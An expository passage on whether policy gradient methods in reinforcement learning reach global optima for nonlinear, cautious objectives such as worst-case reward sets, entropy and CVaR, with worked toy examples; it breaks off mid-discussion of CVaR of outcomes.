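# Can gradient-based learners be trusted to optimise cautious objectives? Nonlinear objectives and suboptimal stationary points in reinforcement learning

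## Cautious objectives, visitation distributions and what gradient ascent guarantees

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour so that it collects more reward over time. Many of the algorithms in use are policy gradient methods, which repeatedly make small changes to behaviour in the direction that increases the objective. When the objective is expected reward, these methods provably lead to the best behaviour under known conditions. Designers who distrust their own reward function may instead want decent performance under every reward that might be the right one, or protection against bad runs. Whether the guarantee also holds for these cautious objectives is a mathematical question, and stating it requires a few definitions.

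### Decisions, returns and visits

The standard model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′|s,a) of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. The return of a run is the discounted sum of its rewards, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the value V of a policy is its average return. Discounting is equivalent to running the process without discounting and stopping it at a random time, after 1/(1−γ) steps on average (Klein, 2024, *Dynamic Approaches for Stochastic Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning*). A discount factor of 0.99 therefore corresponds to a horizon of about a hundred steps.

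Several points below use a toy example in which a robot faces two doors in a row. It opens the first with probability p and, once through, opens the second with probability q. If it leaves either door closed, the run ends with no reward. Passing through the second door gives a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the value is 0.9pq because the reward comes one step after the start.

The object that ties the whole subject together is the visitation distribution, which many authors call the occupancy measure:

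λ(s,a) = (1−γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a)

The visitation distribution λ gives the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s taking action a. The factor (1−γ) makes the shares add up to one, following the convention in *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (Milosevic and Scherf, 2025). Other papers, including *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Zhang, Koppel and colleagues, 2020), omit the factor, so their λ adds up to 1/(1−γ), but this makes no substantive difference.

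Expected reward takes a very simple form in terms of λ. The value is a sum over time steps of γᵗ times the expected reward at step t. Collect the terms by state and action instead of by time, and the sum becomes

V = (1/(1−γ)) Σ r(s,a) λ(s,a) = ⟨r, λ⟩ / (1−γ)

The angle brackets mean multiplying entry by entry and adding the results. Ordinary expected reward is therefore linear in the visitation distribution, with the rewards as fixed coefficients. In the door example, the only rewarded entry is "second door, open". Its share of time is 0.09pq, and dividing by 0.1 recovers 0.9pq.

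Zhang and colleagues note that a policy can also be recovered from its visitation distribution, at least in the states it visits, by dividing λ(s,a) by the total share of time spent in s. Some policy can achieve a given visitation distribution exactly when the distribution satisfies a set of linear balance equations (the share of time in a state equals what starts there plus what flows in). The achievable distributions form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces, so the average of any two is also achievable.

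Averaging policies can give a different result from averaging their visitation distributions. For the robot that never opens a door and the robot that always opens both, averaging the visitation distributions gives the visits of a robot with p = ½ and q = 1, which earns 0.45, halfway between 0 and 0.9. Averaging their action probabilities gives p = q = ½, which earns 0.225. The probabilities of early and later choices multiply, so an objective that is linear in λ can be nonlinear in π.

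A general utility is any objective F(λ), linear or not. Zhang and colleagues list several unrelated to caution: spreading visits as evenly as possible to explore, staying close to a demonstrator's visits, and earning reward with a penalty for exceeding a cost budget.

### Two kinds of caution

A reward function has to put a number on everything the agent might do, and for many tasks nobody knows the numbers. How many minutes saved are worth one trampled flower bed? A wrong answer would matter less if the agent behaved roughly as people do, but optimisation pushes behaviour towards whatever the written reward overrates. A designer who sees this coming can refuse to pick a single reward, write down a collection ℛ of rewards that all look plausible (the reward uncertainty set), and aim for the policy whose worst score across the collection is highest:

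F(λ) = min over r in ℛ of ⟨r, λ⟩

Suppose a garden robot can sweep or water at each step, and its designer cannot tell which of the two its owners care about. One plausible reward gives 2 per step for sweeping and 0 for watering, and the other gives 0 for sweeping and 1 for watering. If the robot sweeps for a share p of its time, it scores 2p under the first reward and 1−p under the second. If the designer gives the two rewards equal odds and maximises the average score, the robot sweeps all the time, with an average of 1 and a worst case of 0. A cautious designer instead maximises the smaller of 2p and 1−p, which gives p = 1/3 and a score of 2/3 whichever reward is right. Both scores are linear in λ, but their minimum has a kink at p = 1/3, and the best policy under the cautious objective has to mix its actions. With a single known reward, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises.

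Caution about outcomes is a different thing. Here the designer knows the reward and worries about luck, since the same policy in the same world can have good runs and bad ones. The usual tool is conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR. At level α it is the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases, so that α = 1 gives back the ordinary average. For a random return Z that one wants to be high, the formula is

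CVaR at level α = max over t of { t − (1/α) E[max(t − Z, 0)] }

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Convergence and Optimality of Policy Gradient for Markov Coherent Risk*, state it with the signs reversed, because they minimise costs and so high values are bad.

Suppose a gamble returns 10 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1, so its average is 9. The worst fifth of cases consists of the tenth that returns 0 and another tenth that returns 10, so the CVaR at level 0.2 is 5. (The formula is maximised at t = 10, where it also gives 10 − 5 × 1 = 5.) A sure return of 8 has a lower average than the gamble but a higher CVaR at level 0.2, and their CVaRs are equal at α = 0.5. Huang and colleagues use an equivalent definition throughout, in which CVaR is the lowest average an adversary can produce by multiplying the probability of each outcome by anything up to 1/α while keeping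 the total at one. At level 0.2 the adversary can raise the probability of a zero from 0.1 to 0.5, which lowers the average to 5.

There are two ways to apply a risk measure to a process with many steps. Static risk applies it once, to the total return of a whole run. Nested risk applies it again at every step, to everything that follows. The main example of nested risk is the Markov coherent risk that Huang and colleagues study. Static and nested risk generally give different results.

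CVaR can also help a designer who is unsure about the reward. If she can attach probabilities to the candidate rewards, she can take the CVaR of ⟨r, λ⟩ across them, moving α from 1 (the average) towards 0 (the worst candidate). The formula is the same as before, but it is now applied to variation between reward functions instead of variation between runs. Each candidate's score is linear in λ, so λ determines the CVaR across rewards. It does not determine the CVaR of the return, which also depends on which visits happen together in the same run. Suppose the owners of the garden robot care only about sweeping. One robot tosses a coin at the start and then either sweeps or waters for ever, while another tosses a fresh coin at every step. Both spend half their time sweeping on average, so they have the same average return. The first gets zero return in half of its runs, so its CVaR at level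 0.5 is zero, while the second almost never gets a low return.

(The robot with the single coin has to remember its toss, so its rule is not a policy in the narrow sense above. For a policy that looks only at the present state, λ does fix the behaviour and hence the spread of returns, but through a roundabout and generally nonlinear route.)

Gathering more experience also helps with only one of the two kinds of caution. After a thousand more runs, the robot can estimate the distribution of returns precisely, but it still won't know whether the owners prefer swept paths or watered beds unless someone tells it.

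### Gradient ascent and where it stops

The simplest setting for theory is the tabular one, with a separate adjustable number for every state and action. Take those numbers to be the probabilities π(a|s) themselves. Write Q(s,a) for the expected return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on, and d(s) for the share of time that π spends in state s. Then the slope of the value with respect to one entry of the table is

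∂V/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s,a) / (1−γ)

Raising an action's probability changes the objective at a rate, or slope, that depends on how good the action is and how often the agent gets the chance to take it. Projected gradient ascent computes these slopes, moves the table of action probabilities a small step in their direction, and then projects the result onto the nearest table of valid probabilities. The baseline theory assumes that the learner knows the slopes exactly, but in practice it has to estimate them from sampled runs.

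The process comes to rest at a stationary point, a policy at which no small permitted change improves the objective to first order. In symbols, for every alternative policy π′,

⟨π′ − π, ∇V(π)⟩ ≤ 0

For smooth objectives and small enough steps, classical optimisation theory guarantees only that gradient ascent converges to stationary points. A stationary point may be a global maximum, a lower local maximum, a saddle point or part of a flat region. The designer cares about the suboptimality gap, which is the difference between the best attainable value and the value of the policy where learning stopped.

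The word "stationary" has two unrelated meanings here. Much of the literature calls a policy stationary if it uses the same action probabilities in a given state at every time step, whereas a stationary point is defined by the slope of the objective. *Global Optimality Guarantees For Policy Gradient Methods* (Bhandari and Russo, 2019) uses "stationary policy" and "stationary point" side by side, and a newcomer can easily confuse them. "Time-invariant policy" is a safer name for the first. Almost no time-invariant policy one writes down is a stationary point. Klein restates the textbook theorem that, for discounted expected reward, a policy allowed to change its rule from step to step can do no better than the best time-invariant policy.

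What would make a stationary point trustworthy? Gradient domination is the standard answer. An objective J has this property if, for some constant C and every policy π,

J* − J(π) ≤ C · max over π′ of ⟨π′ − π, ∇J(π)⟩

where J* is the best attainable value. The left side is the suboptimality gap. The right side measures how far π is from being stationary, since it is the steepest first-order gain still on offer. At a stationary point the right side is zero, and so the gap is zero too. Near a stationary point the gap is small, which is what lets one turn convergence to stationary points into convergence to the optimum. Every smooth concave function satisfies the inequality with C = 1. The useful cases are the functions that satisfy it without being concave.

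### The guarantee for expected reward

Expected reward is one of these cases. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, and Bhandari and Russo showed this at about the same time by different arguments. Both start from the fact that the value is not concave in the policy. In the two-door example, the value halfway between "never open" and "always open" is 0.225, whereas a concave function would be at least 0.45 there.

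The door example also shows that the result needs conditions. The partial derivatives of 0.9pq are 0.9q with respect to p and 0.9p with respect to q, so both are zero at p = q = 0. A robot that never opens either door is therefore at a stationary point with value 0, although 0.9 is achievable. Opening the first door gains nothing if the robot would refuse to open the second, and its behaviour at the second door makes no difference if it never gets there.

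If we change only where the robot starts, so that half of the training runs begin at the second door, the training objective becomes 0.45pq + 0.5q. Its slope in q is at least 0.5 everywhere, so no policy with q below 1 is stationary. At q = 1 the slope in p is 0.45, so a stationary policy must also have p = 1. The best policy is therefore the only stationary point left, even though the objective is still not concave. Its value at p = q = ½ is 0.3625, which is below 0.475, the average of its values at p = q = 0 and p = q = 1.

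The general proof follows the same lines. It begins with the performance difference lemma, which Agarwal and colleagues take from earlier work by Kakade and Langford. Define the advantage A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), the amount by which action a beats the current policy's own average in state s. Then the gap between the optimal policy π* and the current policy π is exactly

V* − V = (1/(1−γ)) Σₛ d*(s) Σₐ π*(a|s) A(s,a)

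where d* is the share of time the optimal policy spends in each state. The advantages belong to the current policy and the visits to the optimal one. So if π is worse than π*, there must be a state that π* visits in which some action has a positive advantage under π. The learner does not have to discover the whole optimal plan to find an improvement, because a single better action in a single state is enough.

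From here to gradient domination takes three moves. First, replace what π* would do in each state by the most advantageous action there, which can only increase the right side. Next, replace the optimal policy's visits d*(s) by the current policy's visits d(s). This costs a factor D, the largest value of d*(s)/d(s) over all states. What remains is a sum of the best advantages, weighted by how often the current policy visits each state, and that sum is exactly the steepest first-order gain, by the slope formula above. Hence

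V* − V ≤ D · max over π′ of ⟨π′ − π, ∇V(π)⟩

The number D is the coverage ratio (Agarwal and colleagues call it the distribution mismatch coefficient). It is infinite for the timid robot that always starts at the first door, because the optimal policy spends 9% of its discounted time at the second door and the robot spends none. The inequality then guarantees nothing. D stays finite for every policy if the starting distribution gives some probability to each state the optimal policy visits. A policy whose runs start in state s with probability μ(s) spends at least a share (1−γ)μ(s) of its discounted time there, so D is at most the largest d*(s)/μ(s) divided by 1−γ. The designer can therefore train the agent from scattered starts and still get a guarantee for the single start from which it will be judged.

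Agarwal and colleagues use this inequality to prove that projected gradient ascent gets within any chosen distance ε of the optimum in a number of steps proportional to D²/ε², though this number can be enormous. The guarantee applies to the best policy found along the way, not necessarily the last. They also study the softmax table, which practitioners prefer because its entries can be any real numbers (the learner exponentiates and rescales them to get probabilities). Its gradient has an extra factor π(a|s), so it can be close to zero merely because the policy almost never takes a good action. Gradient ascent still converges to the optimum in the limit if every state has some chance of being the starting state. They left open whether it converges without this condition.

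Bhandari and Russo, who minimise costs, reach the same conclusion through policy iteration, which repeatedly switches to the action that looks best for one step, assuming the old policy is followed afterwards. They show that the full problem has no suboptimal stationary points if the starting distribution covers the states the optimal policy visits, the policy class always contains the improved policy, and the one-step problem has no suboptimal stationary points. A complete table of action probabilities meets the last two conditions, because the one-step problem is linear in those probabilities and the improved policy is also a table.

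Their counterexample shows how much the guarantee depends on the policy being tabular, with a separate probability for each state. An agent moves between a left and a right state. Staying left costs 1 per step, staying right costs nothing, and each move costs 2. When the discount factor γ is above ½, the best plan is to go right and stay there. Suppose the agent must use the same probability θ of choosing "right" in both states. The best plan is still available at θ = 1, but if θ starts near 0, increasing it slightly raises the total cost, because the agent moves right more often and then nearly always comes straight back. Gradient descent therefore takes θ to 0 and leaves it there. With a separate probability for each state, the agent doesn't get stuck, because it first learns to stay right when it happens to be there, and moving right from the left state then lowers its total cost.

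So for expected reward, with a full table, exact slopes and adequate coverage, an agent that has stopped improving has found the best policy. The performance difference lemma compares two policies under one fixed reward, so it does not directly apply to a utility F that is nonlinear in λ. By the chain rule, F behaves to first order around the current policy like expected reward with the reward set to ∂F/∂λ(s,a), but this reward changes as the policy changes. Given coverage, a stationary point of F is therefore a policy that is optimal for the reward F generates at that policy, which is weaker than being optimal for F. For example, suppose the garden robot's objective is (p − 0.4)², where p is again its share of sweeping. At p = 0, a little sweeping lowers the score, so the robot stays at 0.16, even though sweeping all day would score 0.36. Poor coverage is not the cause, because there is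 only one state.

That objective is artificial, and the ones designers care about may be easier to optimise. Zhang and colleagues described it as an open question whether the stationary points of general utilities "give reasonable policies", and answered yes for objectives that are concave in λ. Huang and colleagues proved that gradient domination fails in general for Markov coherent risk. Milosevic and Scherf argue that the form of the objective hardly matters for deep learning, because deep learners only ever take local steps on an uneven objective surface. Their argument concerns which algorithms one can run and gives no bound on where those algorithms end up. The open questions are which cautious objectives guarantee that every stationary point is globally optimal, and how much an agent can lose under those that do not.

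## The view that gradient learners reach the optimum: objectives concave in visitation

The case for trusting gradient learners with nonlinear objectives is that an objective can be concave in the visitation distribution λ even when it is neither convex nor concave in the policy. Optimisation theorists call this hidden concavity (or hidden convexity, if they minimise). Zhang and colleagues proved that, under some regularity conditions, every stationary point of such an objective is an optimal policy. The learner can therefore adjust the policy directly, without converting the problem into one over λ.

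### Which objectives qualify

A designer who has no reward function yet may want the agent to see as much of its surroundings as possible. She can maximise the entropy of the state visits, −Σ d(s) ln d(s), where d(s) is again the agent's share of time in state s. The entropy is zero when the agent spends all its time in one state and largest when it divides its time equally among all states. If she has recordings of a competent demonstrator who spends a share m(s) of the time in state s, she can instead maximise −Σ d(s) ln(d(s)/m(s)). This is minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and its maximum is zero, reached when the agent's shares of time match the demonstrator's. Both functions are concave in λ.

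A limit on cost can also be written as a concave objective. Suppose each action in each state has a cost c(s,a) and the designer wants the expected cost ⟨c, λ⟩ to stay below a budget C. She can add to the expected reward a barrier term β log(C − ⟨c, λ⟩), which falls towards minus infinity as the expected cost approaches C. The logarithm of a linear function is concave, so the sum is concave. Zhang and colleagues give a less obvious example, in which each state and action has a list of features and the agent maximises the smallest eigenvalue of the features' second-moment matrix. This pushes the agent to explore whichever combination of features it has explored least. The objective is a minimum of linear functions of λ, so it is concave but has kinks, like the garden robot's worst-case score.

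Entropy shows the gap between the two sets of coordinates in a case small enough to work by hand. A robot starts in a shed. At every step it leaves for the garden with probability p, and the door locks behind it, so it never comes back. With γ = 0.9, the share of time it spends in the shed is

x = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9p)

and its entropy is −x ln x − (1−x) ln(1−x). The best it can do is to split its time equally, which takes p = 1/9 and gives an entropy of ln 2, or about 0.693. A robot that leaves at once (p = 1) spends a tenth of its time in the shed and has an entropy of 0.325. Halfway between these two policies, at p = 5/9, the entropy is about 0.451. A concave function would be at least 0.509 there, the average of the two ends, so the entropy is not concave in p. In terms of x it is an ordinary concave hump with its peak at ½.

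### Why Bellman's equation fails and the gradient survives

Most classical reinforcement learning algorithms rely on Bellman's equation, which defines the value of a state as the reward for the best action plus the discounted value of wherever that action leads. This works because rewards add up. The reward an agent has already collected is fixed by the time it reaches a state, so it does not affect which continuation is best.

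Entropy has no such property. Whether the robot in the shed should leave depends on how much time it spends there overall, including in other runs. Staying is better if it leaves too readily, and leaving is better if it rarely leaves, so no fixed number for being in the garden can give the right answer in both cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that temporal-difference learning and Q-learning, two standard methods built on Bellman's equation, do not apply to general utilities, and that even the value function has no clear definition.

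The slope of the objective still exists, and the chain rule gives it. If θ stands for the policy's adjustable numbers, then

∇F(λ(θ)) = Σ (∂F/∂λ(s,a)) ∇λ(s,a)

This is the ordinary policy gradient for the reward R = ∂F/∂λ, held fixed at its current value. For a table of action probabilities it becomes

∂F/∂π(a|s) = d(s) Q(s,a)

where Q now uses R as its reward. (The factor 1/(1−γ) from the formula for expected reward is missing because λ here adds up to one.) The form of R shows what each objective encourages:

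| Objective | F(λ) | Reward R(s,a), up to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | ⟨r, λ⟩ | r(s,a) |
| Entropy of state visits | −Σ d(s) ln d(s) | −ln d(s) |
| Closeness to a demonstrator | −Σ d(s) ln(d(s)/m(s)) | ln(m(s)/d(s)) |
| Reward with a cost barrier | ⟨r, λ⟩ + β log(C − ⟨c, λ⟩) | r(s,a) − β c(s,a)/(C − ⟨c, λ⟩) |

The entropy objective gives higher rewards for rarely visited states. The barrier penalises each unit of cost more heavily as the agent uses up its budget.

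In the shed example, a robot that leaves at once gets R = 2.30 per step in the shed and 0.11 in the garden. The formula gives a slope of −0.198 in p, so gradient ascent makes the robot stay longer. If the robot switched to the best policy for those rewards, it would never leave the shed. A robot that almost never leaves, say with p = 0.01, gets 0.09 in the shed and 2.49 in the garden, and the best policy for those rewards is to leave at once. Repeated switching would therefore make the robot alternate between the two extremes, while small gradient steps take it to p = 1/9. This is one reason Bhandari and Russo's argument through policy iteration doesn't apply directly. Zhang and colleagues remark that their conditions and Bhandari and Russo's seem rather different in nature, and leave open how the two are related.

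Estimating the gradient from experience is harder than for expected reward, because R depends on λ, which the learner does not know. Zhang and colleagues were wary of estimating λ directly, since estimates of a distribution over a large space converge slowly. They use the fact that a concave function is the lower envelope of linear ones:

F(λ) = min over z of { ⟨z, λ⟩ − F*(z) }

Here z is a candidate reward function and F* (the Fenchel dual of F) sets the height of each linear piece. The minimising z is ∂F/∂λ, so the learner can search for the right reward using sampled runs, without first building a table of visits. The error of the resulting gradient estimate shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of runs.

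*Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2023) defends the more direct approach of counting visits, computing R from the counts, and then estimating Q from the same runs. It argues that an average frequency should be no harder to estimate than Q itself. This is plausible for small problems, but the result is unbiased only if the counts are exact. With entropy, for instance, a state missing from the sample gets an infinite reward.

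### The theorem and its proof

Theorem 4.2 of Zhang and colleagues concerns policies with parameters θ from some set Θ. It has four assumptions:

- Each θ produces a different visitation distribution, and both Θ and the set of distributions it produces are closed and convex.
- The slopes of λ(θ) change at a bounded rate as θ changes.
- The inverse map, from visits back to parameters, is Lipschitz: two visitation distributions at distance δ come from parameters at most ℓδ apart, for some fixed ℓ.
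- F is concave, and is continuous on a neighbourhood of the achievable distributions.

The conclusion is that every first-order stationary point is a global maximum.

To see why, take a stationary policy π with visits λ, let λ* be the best achievable visits, and call the suboptimality gap G = F(λ*) − F(λ). Now mix the two distributions:

λ_α = (1−α)λ + αλ*

The achievable distributions form a convex set, so some policy π_α produces λ_α. Since F is concave, F(λ_α) is at least F(λ) + αG. Moving a fraction α of the way towards the best distribution therefore closes at least a fraction α of the gap.

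The next step is to map the mixture back to a policy, π_α. By the Lipschitz assumption, π_α lies within αℓ‖λ* − λ‖ of π. The gain is therefore proportional to α, and the length of the move is at most proportional to α.

But a stationary point has no first-order gains. If the objective is smooth, so that its slopes change at a rate of at most L, then near a stationary point a move of length δ can gain at most Lδ²/2. Putting the two bounds together gives

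αG ≤ (L/2) α² ℓ² ‖λ* − λ‖²

Dividing by α and letting α shrink to zero makes the right side vanish, so G cannot be positive, and π is optimal. Zhang and colleagues apply the smoothness bound to the map λ(θ) rather than to the whole objective, so the proof still holds if F has kinks.

The distribution λ* appears only in the proof. A designer who knew every transition probability could ignore policies and maximise F over λ with standard software for concave problems. A gradient learner has access to neither the transition probabilities nor λ*. The proof shows only that an improving direction exists wherever the gap is positive, and the gradient then gives a direction at least as good.

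For a full table of action probabilities one can write π_α down explicitly. In each state it blends π with the optimal policy π*, and for small α the weight on π* is about α d*(s)/d(s), where d* gives the optimal policy's visits. States that the optimal policy visits more than the learner does get a larger push. Differentiating F(λ_α) ≥ F(λ) + αG at α = 0 and bounding the weights by their maximum gives

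G ≤ D · max over π′ of ⟨π′ − π, ∇F(π)⟩

where D is the coverage ratio and ∇F(π) is the slope with respect to the policy. This is the same gradient domination inequality that holds for expected reward, with the same constant, and the proof needs neither a fixed reward nor the performance difference lemma. It only needs F to be concave in λ.

The shed robot can serve as a check. At p = 1 the entropy is 0.325, which is 0.368 below the maximum of 0.693. Moving a tenth of the way towards the best visits (α = 0.1) raises the shed's share from 0.1 to 0.14, so p falls to about 0.68. The entropy rises to 0.405, and concavity guarantees at least 0.362. Moving a hundredth of the way (α = 0.01) lowers p to about 0.957 and raises the entropy to 0.334, against a guaranteed 0.329. In both cases the gain is roughly proportional to the change in p.

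The slope of the entropy with respect to p is ln((1−x)/x) times dx/dp. Since dx/dp is negative everywhere, the slope is zero only where x = ½. The slope is −0.198 at p = 1 and infinitely steep upwards at p = 0, so neither end is stationary. The optimum p = 1/9 is therefore the only stationary point, although the entropy is not concave in p.

### Where the assumptions matter

Invertibility alone does not rule out suboptimal stationary points. *Stochastic Optimization under Hidden Convexity* (Fatkhullin, He and Hu, 2024) gives a simple example, restated here as a maximisation. Maximise x² for x between 0 and 1. The objective is linear in u = x², and x = √u recovers x from u. Yet gradient ascent started at x = 0 stays there, because the slope is zero. Mixing the starting point with the optimum, with weight α on the optimum, moves u from 0 to α and gains α, but it moves x by √α, which is much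 larger than α when α is small. The gain is the square of the distance moved in x, so it is not first-order in that distance. If x has to stay above some positive δ, the inverse map has a bounded slope and the bad stationary point disappears.

The timid robot from the two-door example fails more drastically, because its visits do not determine q. Mixing in a fraction α of the visits of a robot that opens both doors gives a policy with p = α and q = 1. q therefore jumps from 0 to 1 however small α is, so the inverse map is not even continuous. Zhang and colleagues rule this out for full tables by requiring every state to have some chance of being the starting state. Their bound on ℓ is 2 divided by the smallest starting probability (for visits that add up to 1/(1−γ)). If the least likely starting state starts one run in a thousand, the bound is 2,000. The shed example does not need to meet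 the requirement because the robot has no choices to make in the garden.

The proof assumes that the set of achievable visitations λ is convex, which excludes many restricted policy classes. In Bhandari and Russo's left–right example, the total cost rises and then falls as the shared probability θ goes from 0 to 1. Because cost is linear in λ, it could only rise or only fall if the visitations traced out a straight segment, so they must trace out a curve. Usually no policy in the class achieves a mixture of two points on that curve, so the proof fails at its first step. Neural-network policies raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

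### How fast the gap closes

For a learner with exact slopes, the mixing argument also gives a rate. If the slopes of the objective change at a rate of at most L and the learner uses steps of size 1/L, each update does at least as well as moving to π_α would, apart from an error of at most L times the squared length of that move. Let B be the largest distance between two achievable visitation distributions and set M = Lℓ²B². Then the gap G after k steps satisfies

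G(k+1) ≤ (1−α) G(k) + α² M

for every α between 0 and 1. The best choice, α = G(k)/(2M), gives G(k+1) ≤ G(k) − G(k)²/(4M). It follows that 1/G grows by at least 1/(4M) at every step, and so the gap after k steps is at most 4M/(k+1). (If the gap is very large at first, α = 1 is the best choice for one step.)

So the number of steps needed for a gap of ε is proportional to 1/ε. For expected reward with a full table, Agarwal and colleagues had proved a bound proportional to 1/ε². Expected reward is linear in visitation, and therefore concave, so the general theorem covers this case and improves on their bound.

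If F is strongly concave, meaning that it curves downwards at a rate of at least μ in every direction, convergence is faster. The value of F at the mixture λ_α is then above the straight line between its endpoints by at least (μ/2)α(1−α)‖λ* − λ‖². For small enough α this extra term is larger than the error term, so G(k+1) ≤ (1−α)G(k) with α fixed, of the order of μ/(μ + Lℓ²), and the gap shrinks exponentially. Ordinary reward is linear and lacks the extra term, so Zhang and colleagues remark that general utilities can be easier to optimise than ordinary ones.

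The guarantee of an exponential rate requires the objective to be curved in the full state-action distribution λ. If two actions lead to exactly the same next states, swapping one for the other changes λ but not the entropy of state visits, so that objective is flat in that direction and the exponential rate doesn't follow. The entropy of state-action visits has no such flat directions.

The constants are large. For full tables, Zhang and colleagues bound the gap by

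20 L |S| K² / ((1−γ)² (k+1))

where |S| is the number of states and K is the largest ratio between the optimal policy's share of time in a state and that state's starting probability. For expected reward with rewards up to 1, they take L = 2γA/(1−γ)³ with A actions. With 16 states, 4 actions, γ = 0.9 and K at its lowest possible value of 1, the bound is 230 million divided by k+1. Guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 would take more than two billion exact gradient steps. A worst-case bound can overstate the real number by a wide margin, but nobody could use this one to decide when to stop training.

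The absence of bad stationary points does not guarantee fast convergence in general, either. Fatkhullin and colleagues cite a function studied by Jarre that is hidden convex and has a single minimum. From one starting point, any method that only goes downhill needs a number of steps exponential in the dimension to reduce the function by 75 per cent.

### The Frozen Lake experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on Frozen Lake, a standard toy problem where an agent crosses a grid of 16 squares by moving up, down, left or right. Some squares are holes that end the run, and reaching the goal earns a reward of 1. They first compared their gradient estimates with brute-force calculations for the entropy, imitation and constrained-reward objectives. As the number of samples grew, the estimated and brute-force gradients came to point in almost the same direction.

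They then maximised the entropy of state visits over 100,000 runs. The learned policy spread its visits clearly more evenly than a random policy. In a further experiment, they marked some squares as costly and used the barrier objective with β set to 0, 1, 2 and 4. The agent earned the most reward and hit the obstacles most often with β = 0, and had the lowest reward and cost with β = 4. The barrier policy mostly avoided the costly squares.

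These results are good evidence that the gradient estimator works and that gradient ascent with it moves behaviour in the intended direction, but weak evidence that the learner reaches the global optimum. The entropy experiment compares the learner with a random policy, which a learner stuck at a mediocre stationary point could also beat. It does not compare the learner with the highest achievable entropy, although this could be computed for a problem with only 64 state-action pairs.

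The set-up also does not meet the theorem's conditions. Every run starts from the same square, whereas the result for full tables assumes that any state can be a starting state. The policies are also softmax tables, in which adding the same constant to all the entries for a state leaves behaviour unchanged. Many parameter settings therefore produce the same λ, so the map has no inverse. Ascent may well still reach the optimum here, but the experiments do not test the theorem's prediction.

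### Learning from noisy slopes

The 2020 convergence theorem assumes exact gradients, which no learner has. Fatkhullin and colleagues removed this assumption for all hidden convex problems, including airline booking limits and some control problems. They study projected stochastic gradient descent, a simple method that uses one noisy but unbiased gradient estimate per step. They also give a shorter proof that stationary points are optimal. By the chain rule, a stationary point in the original coordinates is also stationary in the convex coordinates, where every stationary point is a global minimum. This step requires the map's matrix of derivatives to be invertible, which the Lipschitz inverse guarantees. The shorter proof does not require those derivatives to change at a bounded rate.

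The paper's main result is that the method needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples to get within ε of the optimum, or 1/ε under hidden strong convexity (ignoring logarithmic factors). Halving the tolerance therefore multiplies the samples by eight in the first case and by two in the second. The factor is four for ordinary convex problems. It is sixteen for smooth non-convex problems with no special structure, if ε is the size of the remaining slope, and the learner then only gets near a stationary point of unknown quality. Without strong convexity, the guarantee for hidden convex problems thus requires more samples than the one for ordinary convex problems, though the paper leaves open whether 1/ε³ is the best this method can achieve.

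The basic guarantee applies to a smoothed version of the objective, and so to a point close to where the learner ends up. Adding momentum, which averages the current noisy slope with earlier ones, gives a guarantee for the final point itself. A similar 1/ε³ result, which also uses the smoothed version, holds for non-smooth objectives, including those with the kinds of kinks that worst-case rewards create.

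The assumption of unbiased slopes is harder to justify for general utilities than for expected reward, because a reward R computed from estimated visits is usually biased. Barakat, Fatkhullin and He (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities*, address this problem with an algorithm that keeps running estimates of both the visits and the gradient. It corrects the old estimates for the change in policy by weighting each new run according to how likely the previous policy was to produce it. It computes R from earlier runs only, so that R does not depend on the run whose slope it enters. Each parameter update has a prescribed length regardless of the gradient's size, which keeps the weights on the runs from exploding. The algorithm needs only one run per update, whereas a 2021 method by Zhang and others needed large batches.

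For smooth utilities, concave or not, Barakat and colleagues need about 1/ε³ samples to bring the expected slope below ε. For concave utilities, they get within ε of the global optimum with about 1/ε² samples. This improves on the 1/ε³ of plain stochastic descent, but it requires a more elaborate algorithm and an assumption they call strong. The map from parameters to visits must have a local inverse around every parameter setting, and the same Lipschitz constant must hold for all of these inverses. This is hard to satisfy with tabular softmax policies. As an action's probability approaches zero, even a small increase in that probability requires a large change in the parameters, so the constant grows without limit. This problem arises near any optimal policy that never takes some action.

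### Getting one policy instead of a mixture

Hidden concavity has also been useful for problems with hard constraints. The usual methods give each constraint a penalty weight, then alternate between improving the policy under the current weights and raising the weight of any constraint the policy violates. Their guarantees typically hold only for a mixture of all the policies produced along the way. To deploy the mixture, an operator has to store every policy and draw one at random. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that the policy drawn may badly violate a constraint that the mixture satisfies on average. In practice people deploy the last policy instead, which has no guarantee and can oscillate.

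Lu and colleagues add a quadratic penalty for violating the constraints. With the constraint multipliers held fixed, the resulting objective is concave in λ, though not in the policy, so each round is a problem of the kind this view covers, with a reward that changes with the policy. For policies stored as a full table, they prove that the final policy comes within ε of the best reward and violates each constraint by at most ε. This takes on the order of 1/ε² rounds and 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations in total, so halving ε multiplies the number of evaluations by about 64. The constraints limit totals averaged over runs, so a policy can satisfy all of them even if some runs far exceed the limits.

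## The view that risk-averse objectives trap gradient learners

A designer who worries about the occasional disastrous run will probably apply a risk measure like CVaR to the outcomes themselves. The positive theorem of Zhang and colleagues usually doesn't cover this case, because it requires an objective that is concave in the visitation distribution, and risk measures of outcomes are usually convex. A gradient learner can then stop at a policy far worse than the best one, even in a problem with one state and two actions.

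### Mixing scores and mixing outcomes

CVaR creates no suboptimal stationary points if the designer takes it across candidate reward functions. Changing the policy then changes the score ⟨r, λ⟩ under each candidate but not the candidates' probabilities. The expression t − (1/α) E[max(t − ⟨r, λ⟩, 0)] is jointly concave in t and λ, so its maximum over t is concave in λ, and hidden concavity applies.

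If she takes the CVaR of outcomes, the policy changes the probabilities instead. For a random cost Z, the formula with its signs reversed is

CVaR at level α = min over t of { t + (1/α) E[max(Z − t, 0)] }

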